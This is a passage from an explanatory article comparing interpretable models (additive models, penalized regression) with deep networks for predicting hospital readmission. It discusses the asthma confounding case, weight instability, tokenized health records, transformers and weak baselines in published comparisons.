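A person can read any one of these trees, but Najafi and colleagues' model had 300, each with up to 31 leaves. A patient's log-odds is the sum of one leaf value from each tree. The number of past admissions may appear in dozens of trees, each time with different variables, so it has no single effect that a doctor could look up.

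Their gradient boosting model reached an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.705 for logistic regression on the same table. This gap may overstate the benefit of gradient boosting, because the regression used a squared penalty of one fixed strength, and its AUROC rose to 0.716 when a language model first converted the names of diagnoses and procedures into numbers. In Iwagami and colleagues' more even comparison, the AUROC of gradient boosting was only 0.009 higher than that of LASSO regression.

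### One curve per variable

A generalized additive model keeps the sum of a regression but replaces each straight line with a curve:

log-odds = b₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

In logistic regression, fⱼ(xⱼ) is bⱼxⱼ. Here it can have any shape, so a model can assign high risk to both very low and very high heart rates. The second sum covers a few chosen pairs of variables. A reader can view each single-variable term as a graph and each pair as a heat map. Since the prediction is a sum, the listed contributions to a patient's prediction are exact, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes.

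The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, learns these curves by gradient boosting, but each tree for a curve may use only one variable. Training cycles through the variables, taking a small step with each. The trees for sodium, for example, add up to a single sodium curve. According to *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, trees can reproduce sudden jumps in risk that smoother curves miss, and repeating the training on resampled data gives each curve a margin of error.

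*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) used an early form of this method. Its algorithm fits the single-variable curves first, then ranks all possible pairs of variables by how well they explain the remaining errors, and keeps the best few. The paper's model of pneumonia deaths used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 variables. Replacing the continuous measurements with ranges that doctors had defined, such as ages 64 to 68, lowered the AUROC by about 0.01.

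### The asthma case

The pneumonia data came from a large American project of the mid-1990s. Its researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

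Their concern came from a method that learned readable rules from the data. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because doctors admitted them.

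The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as training without the asthma variable, but they could not tell what else needed removing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care and so appeared at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression because, although it too had a negative weight for asthma, they could see that weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

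Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because every curve averages zero across the training patients, deleting one does not bias the rest of the model. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed either pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care also explains these two.

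The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The dataset used zero for rates that were normal or not measured, and 91% of patients had a zero. A model could rank patients well on this data but behave unpredictably at a hospital that records every heart rate.

A readable model lets doctors find a misleading curve, but correcting it by hand takes outside knowledge and some guesswork. If nearly all asthma patients received intensive care, the data can't show how many would have died without it, so nobody knows how high to draw the new curve. Deleting the term treats asthma as neutral, which is still too optimistic if asthma is dangerous. Dropping the asthma column and retraining could be worse, because related columns, such as wheezing, might absorb part of the same effect.

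### Reading a readmission model with 4,456 terms

Caruana and colleagues then applied the method to 30-day readmission at a large hospital. They trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested on 100,823 from 2013, using 3,956 variables per patient. In these data, 8.9% of patients were readmitted within 30 days. The table gives the AUROCs for both tasks.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | 30-day readmission |
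|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (an average of many separate trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

For readmission, the readable additive model with pairwise interactions was practically as accurate as boosted trees. Most of its gain over regression came from the curves for individual variables, and the interactions added only 0.004. Markus, Kors and colleagues found in *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care* that the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies between prediction tasks, so a hospital can't assume the same result on its own data.

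The readmission model had 4,456 terms, too many to inspect one by one, so Caruana and colleagues sorted them by their contribution to an individual patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three months. Next came large amounts of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and verapamil, a heart and blood pressure drug. For another patient with the same predicted risk, the largest contributions came from three cancer drugs, two steroids and a drug for nausea from chemotherapy. A doctor would quickly see from these lists that the two patients need different kinds of help.

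However, a short list of terms leaves out much of the calculation. The average risk of 8.9% corresponds to log-odds of −2.3, and 93% to +2.6, so the terms for the patient with 40 stays must add up to about 4.9. The six largest contribute 1.5, or 30% of that total. Caruana and colleagues estimate that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to a patient, but 100 graphs are too many for a discharge nurse to read.

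A smaller model is more practical to inspect in full. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) used an explainable boosting machine to predict which patients would return to intensive care within three days, and involved clinicians in inspecting the trained model. They note that few studies do this.

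### Effects that differ by diagnosis

A curve for blood pressure applies to every patient in the model, but high blood pressure may matter more after heart failure than after a broken leg. Fitting a separate model for each diagnosis would allow for this, but many diagnoses have too few patients. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization*, developed a compromise called hierNest. It is a logistic regression that splits each variable's weight into three parts:

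weight for diagnosis group d = μ + η + δ

Here μ is common to all patients, η applies to a broad category such as circulatory diseases, and δ applies only to the diagnosis group. If past emergency visits had μ = 0.2, η = 0.1 for circulatory diseases and δ = 0 for heart failure, the weight for a heart failure patient would be 0.3. A penalty like the LASSO's pushes all three parts toward zero, so a diagnosis gets its own effect only if the data support it. The preferred version also favors removing a variable's specific effects together, and keeps a category or diagnosis effect only when the broader effects above it are present.

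Jiang and colleagues used 66,885 hospital stays of Medicare patients in a Midwestern health system, with 3,291 variables, to predict unplanned readmission or death within 30 days. The outcome followed 17% of stays, ranging from 8% for bone, joint and muscle conditions to 39% for one group of blood cancers and other tumors. The final model used 168 variables, 53 of which had the same effect for every diagnosis. Fourteen of the 24 broad categories had no effects of their own. The model contained 13,116 nonzero weights, but these combine into at most 168 for any one patient.

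They tested the method on a separate hospital and on stays from 2020, and calculated the AUROC within each broad category. HierNest had the highest average in both tests, with a smaller lead on the 2020 data. Random forest came last, and separate LASSO models for each category also did poorly. The separate hospital supplied only 1,378 stays, or fewer than 60 per category on average, so HierNest's larger lead there is less certain. The paper plots the AUROCs without listing their values, which makes it hard to judge whether the gain would matter on a ward.

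Wang and colleagues' method, HARNESS, lets a variable's effect be curved and differ between diagnoses. It builds on functional ANOVA, which divides a prediction into a curve for each variable, a surface for each pair of variables, and so on. Each surface may contain only what the curves cannot explain. Otherwise, the same effect could be split between a surface and the curves, and a reader could not tell how important either was. HARNESS adds adjustments for groups of diagnoses and shrinks them when the effects are similar across groups.

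Wang and colleagues tested HARNESS on 18,096 hospital encounters of patients with blood diseases. The outcome was unplanned readmission, an emergency visit or death, which followed 36% of encounters. On a random split, where the held-out patients came from the same years as the training data, the popular gradient boosting program XGBoost did best and HARNESS was usually in the middle. On encounters from 2023, after the training period, HARNESS did best overall and in most diagnosis groups, so a hospital that relied on the random split alone would have chosen a model that did worse the following year. The researchers think XGBoost had overfitted the older records.

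This is good evidence for testing models on later patients, but weaker evidence for HARNESS. Its developers ran the 2023 test themselves, on 1,548 encounters from a single health system. HierNest and HARNESS also share a senior researcher, Jared Huling of the University of Minnesota, so independent groups still need to test both.

### Unstable weights

Readable weights can be mistaken for facts about disease. Variables in a health record tend to occur together, because a diagnosis leads to a drug, which leads to blood tests. Suppose nearly every patient with heart failure takes a diuretic, and hardly anyone else does. The three models below then give almost identical predictions, because each gives a total of 0.6 to a patient who has heart failure and takes a diuretic.

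| Weight for heart failure | Weight for diuretic | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The LASSO penalty makes the version with the negative weight less likely to be chosen, because the absolute values of its weights add up to 1.0 rather than 0.6. The penalty is the same for the other two, so small differences in the data determine which variable stays. In practice, dozens of variables overlap, and each variable's weight depends on which others are in the model.

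Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps (2022), in *Why predicting risk can't identify 'risk factors'*, measured how consistently variables keep the same sign across LASSO models. They built 457 models for nine outcomes, including heart attack and stroke but not readmission, using seven databases from the United States, Germany and Japan. For each outcome they varied the database, the definition of the outcome and the choice of patients. Depending on the outcome, only 27% to 54% of the variables that appeared in at least three models always had the same sign. The rest raised the predicted risk in some models and lowered it in others.

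The choice of variables was also unstable. On a scale where 1 means that every model for an outcome selects the same variables, the best result was 0.18, or 0.44 for the most important variables alone. For common outcomes, models from the same database had similar top variables even when the definitions changed, but models from different databases shared few of them. Yet the models' AUROCs were only slightly lower on databases they had not been trained on. Two hospitals could therefore have equally accurate readmission models that attribute the same patient's risk to different variables.

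Additive models have the same weakness. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves would change if they added or removed correlated variables and trained again. In their example of a patient with 40 hospital stays, four terms describe the single fact that this person is often in the hospital, and how the model divides the risk among them is partly arbitrary. It would be better to show doctors the sum of the four terms.

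Even a perfectly stable weight does not show that a factor causes readmission. Prednisone, a steroid, contributed the most to the predicted risk of the patient on cancer drugs, but stopping it would not necessarily make readmission less likely, since the drug may only indicate how ill the patient is. A model based on health records also cannot identify causes that the records omit. Jiang and colleagues point out that social support and transport to appointments strongly affect readmission, but their model had no data on either.

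Past treatment makes the weights still harder to interpret. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues warn that most prediction models are built from data in which some patients had already received the treatment the model is meant to guide. The asthma pattern arose this way, and Caruana and colleagues' readmission model may show the same effect. Patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year had a lower predicted risk, and many of them were dialysis patients who came in once or twice a week. If a hospital reduced those visits because of the low scores, it could remove the care that was keeping these patients out of the hospital.

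## Building a deep network on the whole record

A count table loses the order of events, reduces dates to a few time windows and usually leaves out the notes. A deep network can use this information, but engineers first have to turn the record into numbers that preserve it.

In an invented example, a doctor prescribes a diuretic to a 72-year-old woman with diabetes and heart failure. Ten days later a blood test shows high creatinine, a sign that her kidneys are working poorly, and two days after that the hospital admits her as an emergency. On the day she goes home, a network estimates her risk of readmission.

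### Writing the record as tokens

The first step is to write the record as a sequence of tokens in order of time. Epic has trained a large network this way, which it first called CoMET and later renamed Curiosity. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. Under their scheme, parts of the woman's record would become:

| Event | Tokens |
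|---|---|
| Diuretic ordered | Up to three, from the broad drug group to the exact substance |
| Ten days pass | A time interval |
| High creatinine result | The name of the test, then "top tenth of results" |
| Emergency admission | Start of an inpatient stay, department, main complaint |
| Type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar (E11.65) | "E11", then "65" |

The code for diabetes without complications, E11.9, also begins with the token "E11", so the network can treat the two diagnoses as related. Splitting codes also keeps the vocabulary down to 7,105 tokens. The scheme loses some detail in the measurements because it puts every result into one of ten groups. If the woman's creatinine is already in the top tenth and rises further, her tokens don't change.

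A token's position does not always show when staff could have seen the information. Epic's database records only the day of a diagnosis, not the time, so CoMET's developers usually put diagnoses at the start of the visit, in random order. A prediction made halfway through a visit could therefore use diagnoses that had not yet been made, a form of leakage. Waxler and colleagues avoided such predictions in one of their tests.

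Networks also differ in how they represent time. CoMET has 13 tokens for time intervals, the shortest for one to five minutes and the longest for about six months. *CEHR-XGPT* (Pang, Park and colleagues, 2025), a network developed at Columbia University, has a separate token for each number of days between events, up to about three years. Many earlier networks instead added numbers for the date to the numbers for the event, which can blur the two. For example, if an event counts as 1 when it happened and 0 when it did not, an event that happened on day 6 gives 1 + 6 = 7, and one that had not happened by day 7 gives 0 + 7 = 7. Real networks use hundreds of numbers per event, so identical sums are rare, but a separate time token avoids the problem.

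### Turning tokens into vectors

The network then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that it looks up in a table with one entry per token. The numbers start random, and training adjusts them along with the network's other weights. Tokens with similar consequences tend to get similar vectors, so what the network learns from a common drug can carry over to a rare one of the same type.

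Some networks combine the vectors early. CLMBR, from Stanford University, averages the vectors of all the codes recorded on one day. Its vectors have 400 or 800 numbers, but if they had only two, a diuretic at (0.2, 0.9) and a creatinine test at (0.4, 0.7) would give a day vector of (0.3, 0.8). CLMBR then adds five numbers about time: the patient's age, the days since the previous entry, the logarithms of both, and a marker for the first day on record (Steinberg, Jung and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique*).

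### Recurrent networks and CONTENT

A recurrent network goes through the sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of the patient, which is itself a vector. At each step it combines the old summary with the new visit. In the simplest version, old information fades quickly because every step overwrites part of the summary. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reduces this problem with a separate memory c and a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1:

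c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × new information

summary(t) = o × tanh(c(t))

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i sets how much of the new visit goes in, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory shows in the current summary. The function tanh keeps values between −1 and 1. Each number in the memory has its own gates, which the network recalculates at each step from the new visit and the previous summary.

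If the gate f stays at 0.9, about 35% of an old signal remains after ten visits. In *Readmission prediction via deep contextual embedding of clinical concepts*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied 5,393 heart failure patients who averaged 84 visits each. Over 84 visits, a gate of 0.9 leaves about 0.01% of the signal, while a gate of 0.99 leaves 43%. The network therefore has to learn which information to keep with a gate close to 1.

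Xiao and colleagues used a simpler relative of the LSTM called the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, in which one gate sets the balance between old and new. Their readmission model, CONTENT, doesn't rely on this memory alone. It adds a second vector, θ, for the patient's general condition, such as long-term illnesses. The idea comes from topic models, which describe a document by the mix of subjects in it. CONTENT treats the patient as the document and the medical codes as its words:

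log-odds of readmission = q · h + b · θ

Here h is the GRU's summary of recent events, q is a list of weights, and b is the average of the topic vectors of the codes in the current visit. The dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. A separate small network estimates θ from the patient's earlier visits.

Researchers can partly interpret CONTENT by grouping patients with similar vectors and looking at which illnesses they share. A doctor might learn that the woman belongs to a group with heart failure and kidney disease. But people name the groups after inspecting them, and the GRU's share of the log-odds, q · h, has no such description.

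### Attention and RETAIN

Attention lets a network look back at every earlier visit directly, so it does not have to fit everything into one running summary. It gives each visit a weight and adds up the weighted visits. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, used this idea to build a network whose prediction could be divided among individual codes. It works in five steps:

1. Turn each visit j into a vector v(j) by adding up the vectors of its codes.
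2. Run a recurrent network backward from the latest visit to give each visit a single weight, α(j). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. Run a second recurrent network, also backward, to give each visit a list of weights β(j), one for each number in its vector.
4. Multiply each visit's vector by both sets of weights and add up the results.
5. Apply a logistic regression to the sum.

The recurrent networks produce only the weights. The codes themselves reach the prediction through multiplication and addition, so the contribution of code k in visit j to the log-odds is

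contribution = α(j) × w · (β(j) × embedding of k)

where w is the list of weights in the final regression. With one-number vectors, suppose a heart rhythm disorder has an embedding of 2 and w is 3. If the latest visit has α = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the code adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 1.8 to the log-odds. In an old visit with α = 0.1 and the same β, it adds 0.3. All the contributions plus a constant add up exactly to the log-odds, as in a regression.

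Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on predicting a first diagnosis of heart failure, not readmission. One patient had skin problems for some time, and later a rhythm disorder, valve disease and narrowed heart arteries. RETAIN predicted a 24.7% risk, and the skin codes contributed little. When the researchers reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. A regression on total code counts would have predicted the same risk both times. The example shows that the order of visits affected the prediction, but one chosen patient is not enough to establish that the lower figure was right.

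The method is only partly interpretable. Each code's contribution is exact for a given set of weights, but those weights come from two recurrent networks whose workings nobody can interpret. If a doctor deleted the rhythm disorder from the record, the α and β values of several visits might also change, so the risk might not fall by exactly that code's contribution. Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights explain a prediction.

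The main version of RETAIN used the order of visits but not their dates. When Choi and colleagues added the logarithm of the number of days since the first visit, the AUROC rose by only 0.003. The gain might be larger for predicting readmission within 30 days, where a gap of ten days means something very different from a gap of ten months.

### Transformers

A transformer applies attention to individual tokens and repeats it over many layers. In each layer, the network makes three new vectors from every token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to mix the values:

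weight of token j for token i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

new vector for token i = Σⱼ weightᵢⱼ × valueⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large.

The token for the woman's high creatinine might have scores of 2 for the diuretic, 1 for diabetes and 0 for an old skin complaint, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Its new vector then comes mostly from the diuretic, so it can represent something like "kidney trouble soon after a diuretic". The next layer can combine that with her emergency admission. Each layer runs several such comparisons, called heads, in parallel and then passes every vector through a small ordinary network. The largest CoMET model has 16 layers with 32 heads each.

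Unlike an LSTM, a transformer can link two events years apart in a single step. But in the standard design, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. A sequence of 512 tokens requires about 262,000 comparisons, and one of 8,192 tokens requires 67 million. Developers therefore limit the length, so a network built on "the whole record" often uses only the most recent part of it. CoMET's limit is 8,192 tokens, and many patients' histories exceed it. For those patients, the network drops the oldest tokens, including those for sex, race and age at the start of the record.

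In some transformers, each token can use only the tokens before it, which suits predicting what comes next. In others, each token can use the text on both sides, which works well for processing a finished note.

### Pretraining on patients without the outcome

Training a network with 100 million weights takes more examples than most hospitals have readmissions. Pretraining addresses this by first training the network on a task whose answers are already in every record. CLMBR uses a GRU to process a patient's history and predict which codes will appear on the next day on record. It gives a probability for each of 21,664 codes, and training rewards high probabilities for codes that did appear and low ones for the rest. CLMBR treats the codes as independent given the history, which is false because a diagnosis and its drug often appear together, but Steinberg and colleagues found that this assumption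 worked well enough.

To predict tomorrow's codes, the network has to build a vector that captures much of the patient's state. In a method called linear probing, the researchers then freeze the network, calculate this vector for each patient at discharge, and use it as the input to a logistic regression for readmission. Training the network takes millions of records, but the regression has only a few hundred weights to fit, so CLMBR gave its largest gains over code counts when the researchers had few labeled patients. CLMBR's input included which tests doctors had ordered, but not the results.

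Predicting the next day is a rather short-sighted task. Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *MOTOR*, trained a transformer to predict how long it will be until each of 8,192 codes next appears. It divides the future into periods and estimates a constant daily rate λ for each code in each period. The probability that the event happens by time t is

1 − exp(−Σ λₚ × days spent in period p)

Suppose the rate is 0.010 a day for the first ten days and 0.004 a day for the next twenty. The sum is 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18, and the probability of the event within 30 days is 16.5%. The method can also learn from patients whose records stop early. If a woman moves away after 12 days, training uses only her 12 days without the event.

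MOTOR calculates the logarithm of each rate by multiplying a patient vector for that period by a vector for the code. To add a new outcome, a hospital can keep the network fixed and fit only one new outcome vector. It can also fine-tune the network, adjusting all the weights for the new task. Fine-tuning made little difference for MOTOR, but in the CEHR-XGPT study it raised the AUROC for readmission after heart failure from 0.68 to 0.70.

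The choice of pretraining task seems to matter. In the FoMoH benchmark from Columbia, Pang and colleagues compared six pretrained networks of about the same size, using linear probing for 14 tasks. MOTOR and CEHR-GPT ranked patients best on average. CEHR-GPT, a predecessor of CEHR-XGPT, learns to predict the gaps between visits. It used no laboratory tests, so timing may be worth more than test results. However, the six networks differed in several ways, and the benchmark cannot separate the effects of those differences.

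### Simulating the next 30 days

CoMET needs no separate readmission model. During pretraining it learns only to predict the next token in a patient's record. To estimate the woman's risk, a computer uses that ability to write possible continuations of her record:

1. Give the network her tokens up to discharge.
2. Have it calculate a probability for every possible next token.
3. Draw one token at random according to those probabilities and add it to the record.
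4. Repeat up to a set number of tokens. Time tokens move the clock forward.
5. Start again from discharge and produce another future.

One future might contain a clinic visit after a week and a routine blood test. Another might contain an emergency visit for breathlessness on day 9 and a new inpatient stay. The estimated risk is

risk = R / (R + N)

where R is the number of futures with a new inpatient stay within 30 days and N is the number that pass day 30 without one. If 3 of 20 futures contain a readmission, 15 pass day 30 without one and 2 run out of tokens too early, the risk is 3/18, or 17%. The same futures can also supply her chance of an emergency visit or a new diagnosis.

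Because the draws are random, the estimate depends partly on chance. For a patient whose risk according to the network is 13%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points with 20 futures and 3.8 with 80. Waxler and colleagues used between 20 and 80 futures in most of their tests, and found that accuracy kept improving up to about 64, then began to level off. A hospital that ranks patients for follow-up calls would want more than 20 futures, because with 20, chance would decide many places on the list.

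Each time token stands for a range, and the computer moves the clock forward by a midpoint of that range, so a readmission close to day 30 can be counted on the wrong side of the limit. CoMET's vocabulary also has no separate token for death. Events can stop appearing in a simulated record, but the record cannot show directly that the patient died at home before a readmission could happen.

### How NYUTron reads notes

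NYUTron, developed at NYU Langone Health in New York, uses only clinical notes, whereas CoMET uses none. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, reasoned that doctors bring the important facts together when they write. A discharge note may mention that the woman lives alone and could not explain her new insulin schedule, details that may not appear in her codes.

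NYUTron is a transformer with 109 million weights that uses the text on both sides of each word. The researchers pretrained it on 7.25 million notes by hiding 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words) and training the network to fill them in. To complete "started on furosemide for worsening heart ____", the network has to learn some medical language and some medicine. They then replaced the word-prediction step with a simple classifier and fine-tuned the whole network on discharge notes, each labeled by whether the patient returned within 30 days for any reason. The hospital's system sends the note to NYUTron as soon as a doctor signs it.

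NYUTron accepts only 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. The discharge notes used for fine-tuning averaged about 960 words, so it can process less than half of a typical note. When the researchers cut long notes to 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, the predictions improved as the text got longer. A network with a larger limit would probably do better still.

### Data, computing and transfer

The computation needed to train these networks varies greatly. Training RETAIN took about five minutes on a machine with two GPUs, the type of chip that researchers use for training. The table gives the figures for the pretrained networks.

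| Network | Patient records for pretraining | Computing | Use on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLMBR | From a database of 3.4 million | A one-time cost for each hospital | Not tested in the original study |
| MOTOR | Up to 55 million | Up to two weeks on one GPU | New final step fitted in Boston |
| CEHR-XGPT | 2.6 million | One GPU | Over 5,000 codes added for Stanford |
| CoMET, largest | About 106 million | About 1.4 × 10²² operations | Tested on other patients from the same 310 health systems |
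| NYUTron | 387,144 | 24 GPUs for three weeks | Fine-tuned again in Boston |

Pretraining NYUTron took 72 GPU-weeks, even though it had by far the fewest patients, because its notes contain 4.1 billion words and training passed over them 96 times. Fine-tuning took only six hours on eight GPUs. Pretraining also cut the number of labeled notes needed to reach an AUROC of 0.75 from 100,000 to about 10,000. CoMET shifts some of the computation to prediction time, since it may have to generate thousands of tokens for each patient, while the other methods need only a single pass through the record.

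A hospital that cannot afford to pretrain a network can use one trained elsewhere, but that network may not recognize the hospital's codes. When the MOTOR researchers tested their Stanford-trained network on MIMIC-IV, a Boston database, 55% of its usual inputs were missing. It still ranked patients better than simpler models trained in Boston, though the tests covered diagnoses such as stroke and not readmission. In the Columbia benchmark, another Stanford network, Mamba, did worse than the same design pretrained at Columbia, and on some tasks worse than conventional models and gradient boosting, partly because it did not recognize many of Columbia's codes. The Columbia researchers also wanted to test the published MOTOR network but could not because they lacked information about the units of its laboratory measurements.

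Notes avoid the problem of unmatched codes, since a network that handles parts of words can process English text from any hospital. The network still needs local training, however. NYUTron was tested at hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn, and it did better after fine-tuning on notes from the same hospital than on notes from the other, even though both belong to NYU Langone. Jiang and colleagues advise hospitals with little computing power to take a network that someone else has pretrained, preferably on clinical text, and fine-tune it on their own notes.

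CoMET's developers tested it on a random tenth of their patients, so the test does not show how well it would work in later years or at hospitals that don't share data with Epic. Epic offers tools built on the shared data only to hospitals that contribute to it.

### Where the reasons disappear

A doctor could still read the woman's tokens and check them against her chart. Turning the tokens into vectors hides little, because anyone can look up which vector belongs to which token. The reasons for the prediction become hard to follow when the network starts to combine the vectors. After one layer of a transformer, the vector for high creatinine also contains parts of the diuretic and diabetes vectors. After 16 layers, it may contain something from every earlier event, in proportions that depend on all the other events. An LSTM mixes events in a similar way each time it updates its memory.

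With linear probing, the last step is an ordinary logistic regression, and its weights are as easy to print as those of the readable models. But the 768 inputs to the Columbia benchmark's regressions are columns such as "number 212", which don't correspond to anything a doctor could name, unlike a LASSO column such as "admissions in the past year". Staff therefore can't correct an error by hand. If the woman never had diabetes, they have to remove the code and run the whole network again instead of subtracting the points for diabetes.

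CoMET's final step is the easiest to follow because it is only counting, and a nurse could read the simulated futures. Waxler and colleagues regard this as a form of interpretability. If most of the woman's simulated readmissions began with breathlessness, the nurse might arrange for someone to check her weight and diuretic dose in the first week. The nurse could not learn from the futures which facts in her record had made breathlessness likely, because the network calculates each new token's probability in the same unreadable layers.

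## Judging whether deep networks predict readmission better

A hospital that gives up readable explanations should get better predictions in return. The best-known evidence that deep networks predict better comes from Google. Rajkomar and colleagues compared their networks with a modified version of the HOSPITAL score on 21,751 hospital stays in San Francisco and Chicago. The table gives the AUROCs at discharge, with 95% confidence intervals.

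| Model | San Francisco | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | 0.77 (0.75–0.78) | 0.76 (0.75–0.77) |
| Modified HOSPITAL score | 0.70 (0.68–0.72) | 0.68 (0.67–0.69) |

The confidence intervals are well apart, so chance doesn't explain the networks' lead. But the researchers averaged predictions from three network designs and gave the networks the whole record, while the baseline used only the few facts in the HOSPITAL score. Google Research's public summary, *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*, presents 0.70 as the score of traditional methods, although a regression could use more of the record than this baseline did.

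The study's supplement contains a stricter comparison. *Journal Club* (Tangchitnob, 2023), a set of university slides about the study, describes two more logistic regressions, which used every available variable. The simpler one ignored the order of events. The other grouped events into five time ranges, from the last day to more than a year ago. Both were trained with early stopping to limit overfitting.

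Kodialam, Boiarsky and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Contextual Clinical Prediction with Reverse Distillation*, later cited the supplement's results as a case where deep networks "do not necessarily beat strong linear baselines". Allam, Nagy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks versus Logistic regression for 30 days all-cause readmission prediction*, described the supplement's penalized regression as competitive with a recurrent network. Much of the deep networks' lead over the HOSPITAL score therefore seems to have come from using more of the record, which a regression can also do.

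The study also can't show whether doctors' notes improved the predictions. Only the Chicago data included them, yet the AUROC was slightly lower there than in San Francisco. Rajkomar and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion from this difference, because the two hospitals treated different patients.

### Weak baselines

In the Californian study by Jamei and colleagues, a network beat an apparently unpenalized regression by 0.12. Iwagami and colleagues report that the study's random forest, a better baseline, reached 0.77 with just 100 variables, only 0.01 below the network's best score. The practical gain over LACE was also modest. *Predicting 30-day hospital readmissions using ClinicalT5* (Pandey, Tile and Maktab Dar Oghaz, 2025) reports that 24% of the patients flagged by the network returned, compared with 20% of those flagged by LACE.

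Iwagami and colleagues' own study of 38 Japanese hospitals is the most careful test of how the number of variables affects the comparison. They built six versions of the same table, from 102 variables without blood tests to 1,543 with them, and trained four kinds of model on each. The smallest and largest versions gave these AUROCs:

| Model | 102 variables | 1,543 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.740 | 0.764 |
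| Random forest | 0.734 | 0.751 |
| LASSO regression | 0.720 | 0.755 |
| Deep network | 0.664 | 0.720 |

Gradient boosting's lead over LASSO regression shrank from 0.020 to 0.009 as the researchers added variables, although they had expected the machine-learning models' lead over regression to grow. The network improved the most but still ranked last on all six tables.

The Japanese data were hard for a deep network to use well because nearly every variable was a yes-or-no entry for a code, with only a few continuous variables such as age and ten blood tests, and the table didn't keep the order of events. Iwagami and colleagues point out that Jamei's data had more continuous measurements, including vital signs and 26 blood tests, which may be why the network did better there. The Japanese result is good evidence against using a deep network on a table of codes, but the study didn't test the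 recurrent networks and transformers that process a patient's history in order.

Sometimes a baseline is so weak that its score needs an explanation. *Using Deep Learning to Identify High-Risk Patients with Heart Failure* reports an AUROC of 0.597 for its best network, and between 0.506 and 0.510 for logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting. That is hardly better than guessing, which is odd for three established methods. The study's other figures suggest a cause. If researchers calculate an AUROC from yes-or-no alerts instead of predicted risks, it equals

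(share of readmitted patients flagged + share of other patients not flagged) / 2

The logistic regression flagged only 2% of the readmitted patients. Even with no false alerts, the average of its sensitivity and specificity would be (0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.51, and the reported value is 0.510. The random forest flagged 1.2%, which gives at most 0.506, which is also the reported value. The networks' figures appear to fit the same formula. If they do, the networks may have scored higher only because their threshold for an alert was lower, and the study doesn't show which model ranked patients better.

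Studies of intensive care have a similar problem with baselines. Barbieri, Kemp and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Architectures for Predicting Readmission to the ICU*, compared 13 network designs on 45,298 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. The networks predicted whether a patient would return to intensive care within 30 days of leaving it, which happened after 12% of stays. The best design reached 0.739, and the others scored only slightly lower. The networks used up to 992 diagnosis codes, 298 procedure codes and 586 drugs, but the baseline logistic regression had only the latest vital signs and background facts such as age and insurance. Because of this difference in inputs, the study can help in choosing between networks but can't establish whether they predict better than a regression.

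Barbieri and colleagues' use of codes may also have favored the networks. They assumed that a hospital stay's diagnosis and procedure codes were available as soon as the patient left intensive care, which risks leakage. If the patient went back to intensive care during the same stay, the codes might describe the complication that caused the return.

A regression with better variables can do well on this kind of task. *Analysis and prediction of unplanned intensive care unit readmission* reports 0.775 for a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, using statistical summaries of each patient's data. This shows that Barbieri's regression was far from the best a hospital could build, but it doesn't prove that regression beats Barbieri's networks, because the two studies set up the task separately.

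### Short and long histories

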